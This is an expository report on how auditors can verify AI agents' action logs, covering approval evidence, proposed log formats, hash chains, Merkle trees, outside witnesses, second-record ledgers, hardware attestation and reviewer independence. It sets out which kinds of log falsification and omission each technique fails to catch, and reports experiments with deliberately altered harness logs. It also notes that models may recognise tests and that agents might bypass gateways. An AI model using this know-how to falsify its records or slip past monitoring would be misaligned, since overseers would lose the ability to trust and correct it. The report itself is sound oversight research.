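The email tx-23 is enough to contradict the March claim. Without it, tx-31 and the fourth email would have left the claim undecidable. The firm could have avoided both problems with little effort. Zhao recommends that the agent's log include a linking identifier for every email and that the gateway record which program sent each one. The gateway could also check for a grant before delivering anything, which would have stopped tx-23.

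### Why a click does not prove authorisation

The user named on tx-23 apparently clicked to confirm something. The agent's log has the user's account and the time of the click. It also has the recipient and the attachment's hash, but only as details of the email, so nothing in the log shows that the click was for that recipient and that file. The user may have confirmed a different draft, or the agent may have swapped the attachment afterwards.

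The agent's interface also wrote the confirmation, so the evidence comes from the system under review. Companies have long avoided this problem with payments by having one person approve a payment and another make it. For an agent, the authorisation server can provide an independent record of the approval. Kasselman and others (2026), in an individual draft that preceded the AIMS draft on agent identity, state that confirmations in an agent's interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization". They say the agent should instead ask the authorisation server, which can send a notification to the user's phone and issue a grant once the user agrees. They concede that confirmations in the middle of a task may need more design work.

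Another individual draft hosted by the IETF would tie the approval even more closely to the action. It proposes a signed record that commits to the exact contents of the authorised request before the agent sends it. If the agent then changed the attachment, the request would no longer match the record.

The verdict on tx-23 still depends on P-7. If the firm adopted a policy that accepts clicks in the agent's interface, tx-23 might conform. But the auditor would have only the agent's report of the approval. If the policy requires a person to approve the particular recipient and attachment, Zhao's proof implies that no careful auditor could ever call such a claim supported.

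### What an entry should record

No agreed format for agent logs exists yet, but two proposals submitted to the IETF show what one might look like. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes four kinds of record: interactions with users, actions, delegations, and changes in permission. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) specifies a single format with mandatory and optional fields. Both are individual drafts with no official standing. Anyone can submit such a draft, and it lapses after six months unless renewed. Kuehlewind and Birkholz's version was due to expire on 19 November 2026.

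The table compares them with what an auditor would need for a rule like P-7.

| Information | Kuehlewind and Birkholz (sample records) | Sharif |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and its version | Agent only | Both, mandatory |
| Person the agent acts for | Yes | No separate field |
| Tool or service | Yes, with the operation | Yes |
| Recipient, attachment and other details | No | One hash of all the details |
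| Permission | Scope and expiry | Optional link to an earlier authorisation entry |
| Policy | No | Optional reference |
| Result, including refusals | No | Mandatory |
| Time | Yes | Yes, and whether the entry came before, during or after the action |
| Writer of the entry | No | Mandatory if the writer is not the agent |
| Link to related entries | Yes | Yes |

Neither format would settle the claim about March by itself. Kuehlewind and Birkholz's sample action record shows that an agent created a calendar event, but not what the event was or who was invited. An equivalent record for email would omit the recipient. Their samples are only illustrations, and a final format could add these details. The seven minimum fields in Kasselman's draft cover the action and the decision to authorise it, but they also omit the recipient. By Nian and colleagues' proposition, an operator that recorded only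 those fields could not tell whether an agent had followed a rule about who may receive an email.

Sharif omits the details to keep personal data out of the log. An auditor who suspects that an email went to a particular address can check only by obtaining all the details of the request, in exactly the same form, and recalculating the hash. Sharif allows the operator to keep the original data in a separate system, and an auditor checking P-7 would need access to it. Zhao's example suits this check better because it records the recipient in readable form. It records only a hash of the attachment, since the auditor has to know that the approved and delivered files were the same but not what was in them.

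Sharif's distinction between entries written before and after an action is valuable because they support different conclusions. If the harness records a refusal before the action would have run, the entry is evidence that the check could have stopped it. An entry written afterwards may only describe what happened. For actions that change something outside a high-risk system, such as sending a message, Sharif requires an authorisation entry beforehand and expects a second entry with the outcome. The log's writer chooses whether to label an entry as before or after, so an auditor may want an outside timestamp to confirm the label.

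To check a firm's claim that the agent in use is the one it documented, a log needs to identify the agent's tools and controls as well as its model. A change to the approval step can affect the agent's conduct as much as a new model would. Zhao proposes that each run record identify the model, its tool definitions, and the versions of controls such as the approval step. Sharif recommends logging a hash of the configuration and a list of the available tools at the start of each session.

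### When one agent delegates to another

Agents increasingly hand work to other agents, and a log can easily omit who asked for what. Nian and colleagues describe agent A delegating a task to agent B. B uses a third-party add-on, which calls an outside service and receives sensitive data. If the log contains only B's call to the service, the auditor cannot tell that A started the task or that B chose the add-on during the run.

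A delegation record helps show what an agent was allowed to do. Kuehlewind and Birkholz's example names the agent that delegates, the agent that receives the task, the permission it receives (to send email) and the time the permission expires, 29 minutes later. They combine this with records of changes in permission, such as a user's approval that extends an agent's access from reading a calendar to editing it. An auditor can put these changes in order to work out what each agent was allowed to do at any moment. Sharif's delegation entry names the receiving agent and includes a hash of the task description, but limits on what that agent may do are optional.

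The receiving agent also needs to know whether its instructions come from a person. *HDP* (2026), a proposal for recording human authorisation, points out that there is no standard way to check this. Without one, an agent may mistake an attacker's instructions for a legitimate request. The proposal would have every agent in the chain add a signed record, which any recipient could verify. *AIP* (2026) takes a similar approach, in which each agent must state the purpose of the delegation. It also limits permissions, so verification fails if an agent tries to pass on any that it doesn't have.

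These chains show who had permission, but not always who caused the outcome. Agent A may have given a proper instruction that B misunderstood, or several agents may have contributed to a harmful email. Nian and colleagues regard this kind of attribution as largely unsolved. Their blocking program, Aegis, records the agent that made a call but not the full chain behind it.

Researchers have also tested a way to recover some of a log's information from the text that agents produce. The method adds a hidden statistical signal to each agent's writing. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82 to 87 per cent of the text to the right agent. It could help when a log has gone missing, but only if the developer set it up in advance, and an auditor cannot use it to determine whether anyone approved an email.

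### What no field can settle

Even a perfect grant for tx-23 would prove only that someone using the account approved a recipient and a file. The auditor still would not know what the approver understood, because they may have read the file carefully or approved it out of habit.

Experiments suggest that this is a serious gap. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject 960 requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. The volunteers used one of four approval screens:

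| What the screen contained | Unsafe requests approved | Comprehension score |
|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 57.1% |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 67.9% |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 76.7% |
| The same facts, organised around the action's overall consequence | 24.2% | 81.7% |

More information appears to help, although it raised the typical decision time from 16 seconds to 33. The benefit of reorganising the same facts is less certain, because the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. The study was exploratory, with only 20 people per screen. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, and in a real company the log would have shown a valid approval for each one.

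Other evidence supports this. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) includes an exploratory analysis in which participants in the human-approval group accepted 96 of the 238 excessive actions they saw in permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported incidents. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect (some reports involved both). For example, a user who approves a command to run a script also approves everything in the script, which the prompt may not show.

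An operator could log exactly what the approver saw and how long the decision took. An auditor could then judge whether the approver had enough information and time to decide, which is close to Janssen's question about whether a person could have intervened. Approving a 40-page attachment in two seconds would be suspicious, though spending two minutes on it would still not prove that the approver understood it.

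Log fields also can't settle whether an agent followed a rule that depends on meaning, such as a ban on identifying customers in external emails. An email that leaves out a customer's name and account number can still identify them by mentioning their job and village, and two careful readers of the full text may disagree about whether it does. The operator can turn part of the rule into something a machine can check, such as a ban on account numbers in external emails, but the auditor's verdict then applies only to that part. Nian and colleagues leave open how many such rules a better log format could make decidable, and how much more the log would have to record.

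Janssen excludes fairness and non-discrimination for a different reason. They are properties of many decisions taken together, so an auditor could have a complete and accurate entry for one rejected job applicant and still not know whether the agent treats applicants fairly.

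## How can a reviewer know that a log is true and complete?

Even if a log has every field that a rule needs, a reviewer still has to decide whether to believe it. Someone may have changed an entry after the harness wrote it, or the harness may have written a false entry or left an action out. A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries since the harness wrote them, and it is complete if it contains every event that it should. Accountants test completeness separately from "occurrence", which means that the recorded events really happened, and Zhao applies this distinction to agents. Suppliers often offer tamper-evident logs as audit trails, but the techniques behind them protect only integrity.

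### Hash chains

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns data of any length into a short code, and nobody has found a practical way to construct two inputs with the same code. In a hash chain, the code for each entry depends on both its contents and the code for the entry before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an authorisation system for agents that calculates each code like this:

code of this entry = SHA-256(code of previous entry, sequence number, contents of this entry)

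Real codes are long, so this example uses two-digit ones. Suppose an agent emails customers 14, 27 and 52. To produce the code for each log entry, a function multiplies the previous code by three, adds the customer's number and keeps the last two digits. For the first entry, it uses zero as the previous code. An employee later changes the second entry so that the email appears to have gone to customer 31.

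| Entry | Original customer | Original code | Customer after the edit | Recalculated code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 0 × 3 + 14 = 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 2 | 27 | 14 × 3 + 27 = 69 | 31 | 14 × 3 + 31 = 73 |
| 3 | 52 | 69 × 3 + 52 = 259, so 59 | 52 | 73 × 3 + 52 = 271, so 71 |

If the employee changes only the customer's number, entry 2 still carries the code 69, and a reviewer who recalculates it gets 73. If the employee corrects that code as well, the mismatch moves to entry 3, which still carries 59 when the calculation now gives 71. To hide the edit, the employee has to recalculate every code from entry 2 to the end of the log. (The toy function would be useless in practice, because customers 27 and 127 produce the same code.)

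A hash chain therefore reveals that entries were edited, deleted or reordered, unless the person who did it can also rewrite the rest of the log. An administrator who can rewrite all of it can produce a new chain that is as consistent as the old one. The only sign is that the last code is 71 instead of 59, and only someone who kept the 59 would notice. The system in *aiAuthZ* lets operators copy the latest code to outside storage that can't be overwritten.

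Tampering at the end of the chain can also go undetected. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The chain exposed the changes at nine positions but missed those at the last entry, because no later entry depended on its code.

### Digital signatures

A digital signature uses two linked keys. The log's writer uses a private key to calculate a signature from an entry, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits. Someone without the private key who edits the entry cannot produce a valid signature for the new version. Signing also makes it harder for the writer to deny an entry later. If a reviewer obtains two signed versions of the same entry with different recipients, someone with the private key must have signed each one.

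Nian and colleagues rank signed logs above hash-chained ones because an outsider can verify them without relying on the original system. This helps against a hacker or a careless administrator, but not against whoever holds the signing key. If the harness holds the key, it can sign false entries, and an operator that controls the harness can sign a new version of the whole log. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes giving the keys to separate recording programs, which would keep them in protected hardware.

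### Merkle trees

To check a hash chain, a reviewer has to work through the entries. With a Merkle tree, a handful of codes is enough to check one entry, or to check that the log has only grown. For a log with four entries, the log's keeper builds the tree as follows:

1. Hash each entry separately to get the codes A, B, C and D.
2. Hash A and B together to get AB, and C and D together to get CD.
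3. Hash AB and CD together to get the root, ABCD.

A change to any entry changes the root. Suppose a reviewer saved the root last week and now wants to check that the third entry was in the log at that time. The keeper supplies the entry and an inclusion proof, which consists of the codes D and AB. The reviewer hashes the entry to get C, combines C with D to get CD, and combines AB with CD. If the result matches the saved root, the entry was in the log in exactly that form. For a log of a million entries, the proof contains about 20 codes, and the reviewer doesn't need to see any other entries.

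A consistency proof shows that the keeper has added to the log without changing what was there. If three more entries arrive, the keeper builds a small tree over them with the root EFG, and the root of the whole log becomes the hash of ABCD and EFG. The keeper supplies EFG, and the reviewer combines it with the saved ABCD. If the result matches the new root, the first four entries have not changed. Logs of other sizes may need more codes. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) gives a formula for the maximum, which is 21 codes for a log of a million entries. The specification was written for public logs of web certificates, but the method works for any digital record.

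In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach proposed an almost identical tree for cases in which nobody trusts the log's keeper. Their design depends on auditors who keep asking the keeper for proofs. A reviewer who saved an earlier root can expose a keeper who has since rewritten the log, but one who arrives after the rewriting has no earlier root to compare. The guarantee also covers only events that the keeper logged before turning dishonest.

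### Outside witnesses

A dishonest keeper can still maintain one log for the auditor and another for a customer, each with valid codes and proofs. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this problem. When Bindschaedler and colleagues created conflicting versions of their log from ten points, neither the chain nor the tree exposed any of them, because each version was internally consistent.

An outside witness makes it much harder for the keeper to show different readers conflicting versions of the log. The keeper regularly sends the witness its latest root and a proof that the log is consistent with the previous root. The witness checks the proof and signs the new root, without needing to see the entries. The *tlog cosignature* specification lets readers check that enough witnesses have signed a root before they rely on it. If readers require signatures from three out of five witnesses, two conflicting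 versions would need six signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness would refuse to do.

A contributor to the Sigsum mailing list, a forum for developers of public logs, pointed out in 2022 that a single witness's signature means only that nobody has shown that witness conflicting versions of the log. The witness's first signature does not mean even that, because the witness has no earlier root to compare with the new one.

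Publishing the roots on a blockchain, a public database that many independent computers maintain, has a similar effect. In the test by Bindschaedler and colleagues, comparing logs with the published roots exposed all ten conflicting logs. The keeper can still rewrite entries made since the last published root, so publishing often helps.

| Technique | Whose tampering it exposes | Whose tampering it can miss |
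|---|---|---|
| Hash chain | Anyone who cannot rewrite the rest of the log | An administrator who can rewrite all of it |
| Digital signature | Anyone without the private key | The holder of the key |
| Merkle tree with proofs | A keeper who rewrites the log after a reviewer has saved a root | A keeper who gives different readers different logs |
| Outside witness | A keeper who rewrites the log or maintains two versions | A keeper who colludes with enough witnesses |

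### Actions that never reached the log

All four techniques start from the entries the harness wrote. If the harness leaves out an email, it gives the next number to the next entry, and the chain has no broken link. If it records a false recipient, the chain and the witness will preserve the false recipient.

In Zhao's proof, an agent's log looks the same whether the agent sent only two approved emails or also sent an unapproved third and left it out of the log. The claim that a person approved every email is true in the first case and false in the second, but a rule that uses only the log must return the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second case and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so a rule that never gives a wrong verdict must return "undecidable".

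Adding a hash chain, signatures or an outside witness does not let a reviewer detect an action that the harness never recorded. The log's entries can be the same whether or not that action happened, so the codes, signatures and roots calculated from them can be the same too. AIUC-1's optional tamper-evidence controls have the same limit. They can reveal that somebody removed an entry, but not that the harness never wrote it.

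A reviewer needs a record that differs between the two cases to tell them apart, such as the log of a mail gateway that counted three emails. This record comes from a second writer, a party that is outside the harness and keeps its own account of the same actions. Zhao treats such a record as necessary but not always sufficient, since an agent may be able to send email without going through the gateway.

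*HANSARD* applies the same idea to everything an agent does. Separate recording programs watch calls to the model, tool calls, messages between agents, changes to the agent's memory, and delegation. Each program numbers the events on its own channel, so a missing event leaves a gap in the numbers. The design must still assume that the agent has no unwatched channel.

### Can a careful reader spot a false log?

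A log may be good enough in practice even if a reviewer cannot prove from the log alone that it is complete, as long as harnesses usually write accurate, complete logs or a careful reader can tell when something is wrong. *HEARSAY* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that write software. The title refers to the courtroom rule that people cannot prove their own conduct merely by describing it.

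They first had a language model examine the source code of sixteen agent frameworks and required it to quote the code behind each verdict. None of the frameworks kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. Three had an append-only log that the harness wrote itself, and the other thirteen had no such log. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the frameworks and gave the sixteenth partial credit. People did not check this particular finding, and the sample excludes products with private code.

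Dai and colleagues then added a hash chain to the log of one harness, aider, and made the harness falsify the log. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence reporting that every test had passed. The hash chain verified on all 28 runs, as the theory predicts, because nobody had changed the logs after the harness wrote them.

In the main experiment, five harnesses each attempted fourteen programming tasks twice, for a total of 140 runs. Three language models read the logs, the output of the failing test and the final changes to the code. They correctly named the fault in 74 to 91 per cent of runs, compared with at most 17 per cent when they had only the final code. An honest log is therefore useful for finding out what went wrong.

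The readers were much worse at recognising a falsified log. The researchers took 115 of the logs and made a copy of each with one item removed, rewritten or invented. They refined the alterations until a language model comparing the original and the copy side by side could not reliably tell which was altered. Each reader then saw one version at a time.

| Reader | Altered logs flagged | Clean logs flagged |
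|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini flagged more of the altered logs than any other model, but it also flagged two in five clean ones. Claude was best at telling the two apart, but it still missed half of the alterations. In a real audit where one log in 100 had been altered, more than nine in ten of the logs Claude flagged would be false alarms.

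Omissions were especially hard to notice. When the researchers asked directly whether aider's logs were faithful, Claude doubted 7 of the 14 that lacked a reply, but it also doubted 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek doubted more of the honest logs than of the incomplete ones. Claude noticed the invented sentence every time, probably because the log contained no output from the tests the sentence mentioned. No reader can detect an omission that leaves no trace, though newer models may catch more invented entries.

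The models also overestimated the strength of their evidence. They described 87 to 96 per cent of the passages they cited as resting on something other than the agent's own words, but only 41 to 69 per cent did, even counting tool output that the harness itself had copied into the log. A reviewer who uses a language model to read logs should not rely on the model's own assessment of how well its conclusions are supported.

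### Comparing the log with a second record

Dai and colleagues also built a second writer, which kept a ledger that the harness could not alter. A harness has to call the model and act on its surroundings, so they placed a recorder at each of these points. One recorded every request to the model and every reply, and the other recorded every program the harness started and every file it changed.

Software then compared the ledger with the harness's log in both directions. Anything missing from the log was an omission, and anything that appeared only in the log was an invention or a rewrite. Each log format needed a short rule for splitting it into comparable pieces, and some needed exemptions for text that a harness legitimately writes without sending it to the model.

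The most convincing test used three harnesses running GPT-5.5, a model from another company. The researchers fixed the rules and exemptions before any of these logs existed. The comparison reported 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of 84 clean logs. They later ran the other two harnesses under the same rules, and the comparison reported 52 of 56 alterations, again with no false alarms. Since there were none in 140 clean logs, the true rate of false alarms is probably no higher than about 2 per cent for runs like these. The researchers also compared 199 clean logs with ledgers from the wrong runs, and the software flagged every one, so the rules were not simply too lenient to flag anything.

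The comparison did worse in an earlier test on logs that the researchers had not used to write the rules. It reported 109 of 115 alterations, but with only the exemptions they had named beforehand, it also flagged 37 of 115 clean logs. Most of these false alarms occurred because the output of a run's last tool call never goes back to the model, so the ledger of model traffic does not contain it. When the researchers added exemptions after reading the logs, the number of false alarms fell to one. The later tests suggest that the longer list of exemptions was sound, but an auditor who meets a new log format should expect many false alarms until someone has worked out its exemptions.

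The two recorders can also catch different kinds of falsehood. In another experiment, the researchers changed a failing test's output to a pass before it reached either the model or the log, so the ledger of model traffic held the same false result as the log. The other recorder had the test program's exit code, which revealed the failure in all 11 runs where the false result occurred. An operator should therefore choose a second writer to suit the claim being checked. A claim about sent emails, for example, needs a record from the mail system.

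### Omissions that nobody planned

The ledger also revealed a fault that the researchers had not introduced. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends several in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call. The log it saves omits both the original reply and the rejection. The same happens when a tool call includes a setting that SWE-agent does not accept.

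In the GPT-5.5 runs, 19 of SWE-agent's 28 logs lacked tool calls that the model had made. In total, 37 of 412 calls (9 per cent) were missing. Almost all the missing calls were requests that SWE-agent had refused, so the omissions did not hide actions that had taken effect. They would still mislead a reviewer who wanted to know what the agent had tried to do, or whether it had changed its approach after a refusal.

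Among 365 unaltered logs, Dai and colleagues found 33 with gaps that would mislead a reader, and only two of those came from harnesses other than SWE-agent. The incomplete logs looked as orderly as the rest, which makes them hard for a reviewer to spot.

### How far the results reach

The experiment covered five harnesses and fourteen programming tasks, and each run lasted at most seven minutes. An agent that works for days, or that acts through websites and email, would produce far more varied records. The researchers also confined the harness in the GPT-5.5 runs so that it could reach the outside only through the recorder. Many companies' agents have several routes to the outside, and each route would need a recorder or a block.

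The main tests also assume that the operator is honest, but the operator runs the ledger and could rewrite it to match a false log. Dai and colleagues therefore asked the model's provider for its own stored copies of the traffic. For the first three harnesses, the provider returned copies of all 708 calls, and every one matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses added later, it returned copies of only about 73 per cent of the calls, which also matched.

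A provider's copy is good evidence against an operator because the operator cannot change it. But it covers only what passed between the harness and the model, and it would not be independent if an AI company ran an agent on its own model. Zhao recommends guidance that operators should name a second writer for each class of consequential action and routinely compare the two records. If a supplier says its logs are tamper-proof, a buyer can ask which record the agent does not write.

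### Checking the software that writes the log

Reviewers may also want to know whether the operator has modified the harness. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) points out that an operator could replace the audited model or disable a safety filter and still produce a validly signed log, because the same software supplies every field.

Attested execution addresses this problem. The operator runs the program in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of the processor that even the computer's operating system cannot read. The hardware calculates a hash of the loaded code and includes it in a report, which it signs with a key that a reviewer can trace to the manufacturer. If the hash matches a published version of the program, the reviewer has evidence that the operator is running that version. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*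 (2026) notes that this works even though the reviewer cannot inspect the machine. The reviewer must still trust the manufacturer, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) acknowledges.

Attestation exposes an operator who secretly changes the code, but it does not show that the approved code is good. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that the hardware "will faithfully execute whatever code it is given". An attested copy of SWE-agent would still have dropped the refused tool calls from its log.

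Attesting the gateway that carries out an agent's tool calls would be more useful. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest this as future work, since their own recorder does not guarantee that every event reaches it. A reviewer could then check that the gateway was running code designed to record every call, instead of relying on the operator's word. The agent might still be able to bypass the gateway, and an attacker might steal the attestation key.

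### What logging costs

These protections add little delay. Aegis, the blocking program that Nian and colleagues describe, signs and hash-chains its records. Its median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, including the time to check each request against the rules, and 99 per cent of requests took no more than 23.1 milliseconds. In the experiment by Dai and colleagues, the recorder between harness and model added a median of about 1.2 milliseconds. Users would be unlikely to notice either delay.

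Storage is also manageable. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the ledger needed to hold 1.08 times as much data as the logs it checked, made up of a copy of the logs and an independent record of what passed in and out of the harness, which added 8 per cent. The ledger as built took up 2.78 times the size of the logs, because two of the harnesses rewrote their whole log at every step and the system kept each version. Bindschaedler and colleagues used 512 bytes per event, compared with 272 for a plain log, so 100,000 events would need about 51 megabytes.

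The cost of publishing roots depends mostly on where the operator publishes them. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing one root for every 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap secondary network, but $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain. On the cheap network, an operator could publish a root every ten events for about $23 per 100,000 events. At one event per second, only the last ten seconds of the log could then be rewritten without detection. Fees on these networks fluctuate widely, so the figures are only a rough guide.

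None of the sixteen frameworks keeps an outside record, more likely because a framework's developers cannot supply one by themselves than because of the cost, given these prices. The operator has to route the agent's actions through software that the harness does not control, and if the reviewer does not trust the operator, someone else has to hold the outside record.

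## What makes a reviewer independent?

An outside record of an agent's emails is of little use if the person who compares it with the log cannot report what they find. The operator may have hired the reviewer, may decide which files the reviewer sees, and may be able to stop the report. Accountants and certification bodies have long judged independence by relationships like these. A less familiar problem with AI is that a reviewer that uses the same language model as the agent may overlook the same things, even if the operator has no influence over the review.

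### Who controls the reviewer

Suppose the company with the email agent wants someone to check its March log. It could ask the engineers who run the agent, its internal audit team or an outside firm. An insurer or a regulator could also send somebody. To judge how independent the reviewer is, readers of the report need to know who appoints, pays and can dismiss the reviewer, and who decides what the reviewer examines. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) puts the options on a scale from 0 to 3.

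| Control grade | Reviewer | Who appoints and pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent, or the people who run it | Nobody; they review their own work |
| 1 | Another team under the same management | The operator, as employer |
| 2 | A separate organisation | The operator, as client |
| 3 | A reviewer with an enforceable right of access | A third party, such as a regulator or an insurer |

Internal reviewers know the systems, can review every week, and raise fewer worries about confidentiality. But the managers who set their budgets and decide their promotions may also be responsible for the agent. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) warn in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that internal auditing easily turns into "safety-washing", in which a company uses audits to look safe without becoming safer. An audit team that reports to the board is harder to silence than one that reports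 to the head of the product. The scale has no separate grade for such a team.

An outside firm has other clients and a reputation to protect, so one operator has less power over it. But the operator still chooses the firm and can choose a more lenient one next year. Researchers tested changes to auditors' pay as a solution to this problem in a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat.

If a regulator appoints and pays the reviewer, the operator can no longer reward a lenient one. An insurer can do the same, and it has a reason to want an accurate report because it pays for some of the agent's mistakes, but it also wants to sell policies. Ghanem and Al-Bander give grade 3 to notified bodies too, which seems generous because a provider can normally choose its own notified body under the AI Act. That relationship is closer to the one between a company and a firm it hires.

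### How accreditation supervises reviewers

Reviewers at grade 3 "barely exist" for agents, as Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge. Most outside reviewers will therefore be firms that the operator pays, and accreditation is the main way to supervise them. A national accreditation body sends assessors to a certification body to read its procedures, check its auditors' qualifications, review past audit files and watch auditors at work. The assessors return regularly, and the accreditation body can suspend or withdraw the certification body's accreditation. If an auditor had certified the email company after looking at a single screenshot, an assessor who opened the file could ask what else supported the decision. For audits of AI management systems, the assessors apply ISO/IEC 42006.

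This supervision has gaps because assessors see only a sample of audits, and the certification body pays the accreditation body's fees, just as the operator pays the certification body's. The EU makes it harder for certification bodies to shop around by allowing each member state only one national accreditation body, which must be non-profit. But an accredited certification body still depends on the operator for its fee, so its control grade stays at 2. Ghanem and Al-Bander add that ISO/IEC 42006 covers impartiality but not which AI models the auditors use or whether someone could have altered the evidence. They also cite a 2025 review by the Financial Reporting Council, the UK's audit regulator, which found that none of the six largest audit firms formally monitored how their automated tools affected audit quality.

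Someone also has to decide what makes a good audit of an AI system. Manheim and colleagues distinguish standards for AI systems from standards for auditing them. They argue that outside audits need credible standards, which the industry cannot supply by itself. They propose a permanent board to maintain audit standards, as independent bodies do in aviation, accounting and nuclear energy. The board could revise the rules as agents change, but companies might gain too much influence over it, as Manheim and colleagues acknowledge has happened to regulators elsewhere. AIUC-1 does not separate setting the standard from overseeing its audits, because AIUC also authorises the firms that audit against it.

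### Why access matters as much as status

Even a well-qualified reviewer appointed by a regulator can say little about the March emails without the mail gateway's log. Access is an especially serious problem at leading AI companies, which run agents on models they have not released. Until recently, outsiders often tested a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons why this is not enough. An agent could do serious damage inside the company long before release, and many risks depend as much on the company's procedures and monitoring as on the model. Models may also recognise when they are being tested.

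METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed a deeper form of review in October 2026. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* describes how developers could share evidence with it on three subjects:

- **Alignment:** what the developer's internal incidents reveal about its models, and whether training may be hiding evidence of worse behaviour
- **Control:** whether the developer's internal agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them
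- **Research:** how much AI automation speeds up the developer's own progress

Control is the subject most closely related to enforcing an agent standard, because enforcement depends on the agents' permissions and on how well the developer monitors them.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. Later in the year, METR carried out two reviews at Anthropic on very different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on a single document. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data and then redacted most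 of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and tell readers whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

In these two cases, the reviewers with more access could show readers less of the evidence. Readers have to rely on METR's judgement, so its right to describe the redactions is important. METR was at least willing to disagree in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

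METR is hard to place on the scale of control. Companies give it free use of their models but do not pay it for its assessments, and it has no access that it could enforce. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. Gyges also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for accountants. The disagreement over the threshold, published two months later, is some evidence that METR can be critical, but it does not show that METR has authority Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has also avoided the title of auditor. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it never meant to claim that it had audited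 anything or provided meaningful accountability.

In September 2026, leading AI companies promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that these evaluators work continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and have a clear procedure for escalating concerns. They would examine the alignment of the developer's models, the permissions its internal agents have, and how it monitors those agents.

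The first arrangements give evaluators limited access. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research announces that six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, with access restricted to an agreed scope. OpenAI has agreed that the staff may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's agreements with four assessors but finds that they do not provide the employee-level access its chief executive had promised. Apollo Research also warns, in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), that such evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack resources or the company gives their findings little weight in its decisions.

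An ordinary operator can settle most of these questions in a contract. For the email agent, the contract should let the reviewer read both the gateway's log and the harness's log, choose which emails to examine, question staff and report any refusal.

### When the reviewer uses AI

Auditors increasingly use their own agents, partly because an agent can test every transaction instead of a sample. If the operator's agent and the auditor's agent run on the same model, an instruction hidden in a supplier's note may mislead both. Language models also tend to rate their own outputs above others, which makes a model a poor judge of work by another copy of itself.

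Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore grade a review on two more scales. One covers the components the reviewer and agent share, including the model, its tools, its safety filters and the computers it runs on (they call these the "substrate"). The other covers who could have altered the evidence without being detected.

| Grade | Components that reviewer and agent share | Who could have falsified the evidence unnoticed |
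|---|---|---|
| 0 | The same model, instructions, filters, tools and hosting | The agent, because the evidence is its own account |
| 1 | Different versions of the model, but some of the same tools, filters or hosting | The operator or the agent's supplier, who can edit an ordinary log |
| 2 | At most the same cloud service; the model family, supplier and tools differ | The supplier, but only before a witness has recorded the log |
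| 3 | No component that learned from data, and no shared route to the records | Only someone who has broken into the attested hardware |

If either supplier refuses to disclose which model it uses, the components grade cannot be higher than 1. Suppliers will probably resist this rule, but without it they could get a better grade by keeping their models secret. The disclosure also has to describe the configuration actually running. Ghanem and Al-Bander mention a package of safety rules that shipped with most of its rules silently switched off, so two systems could differ in their documentation but have the same weakness in use.

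A conventional program that compares invoice numbers by fixed rules shares no model with the agent, but faulty data can still affect both. If they read invoices through the same connection, and it cuts off long files, neither will receive the last pages. A person who repeats a check by hand also counts as grade 3 for that check.

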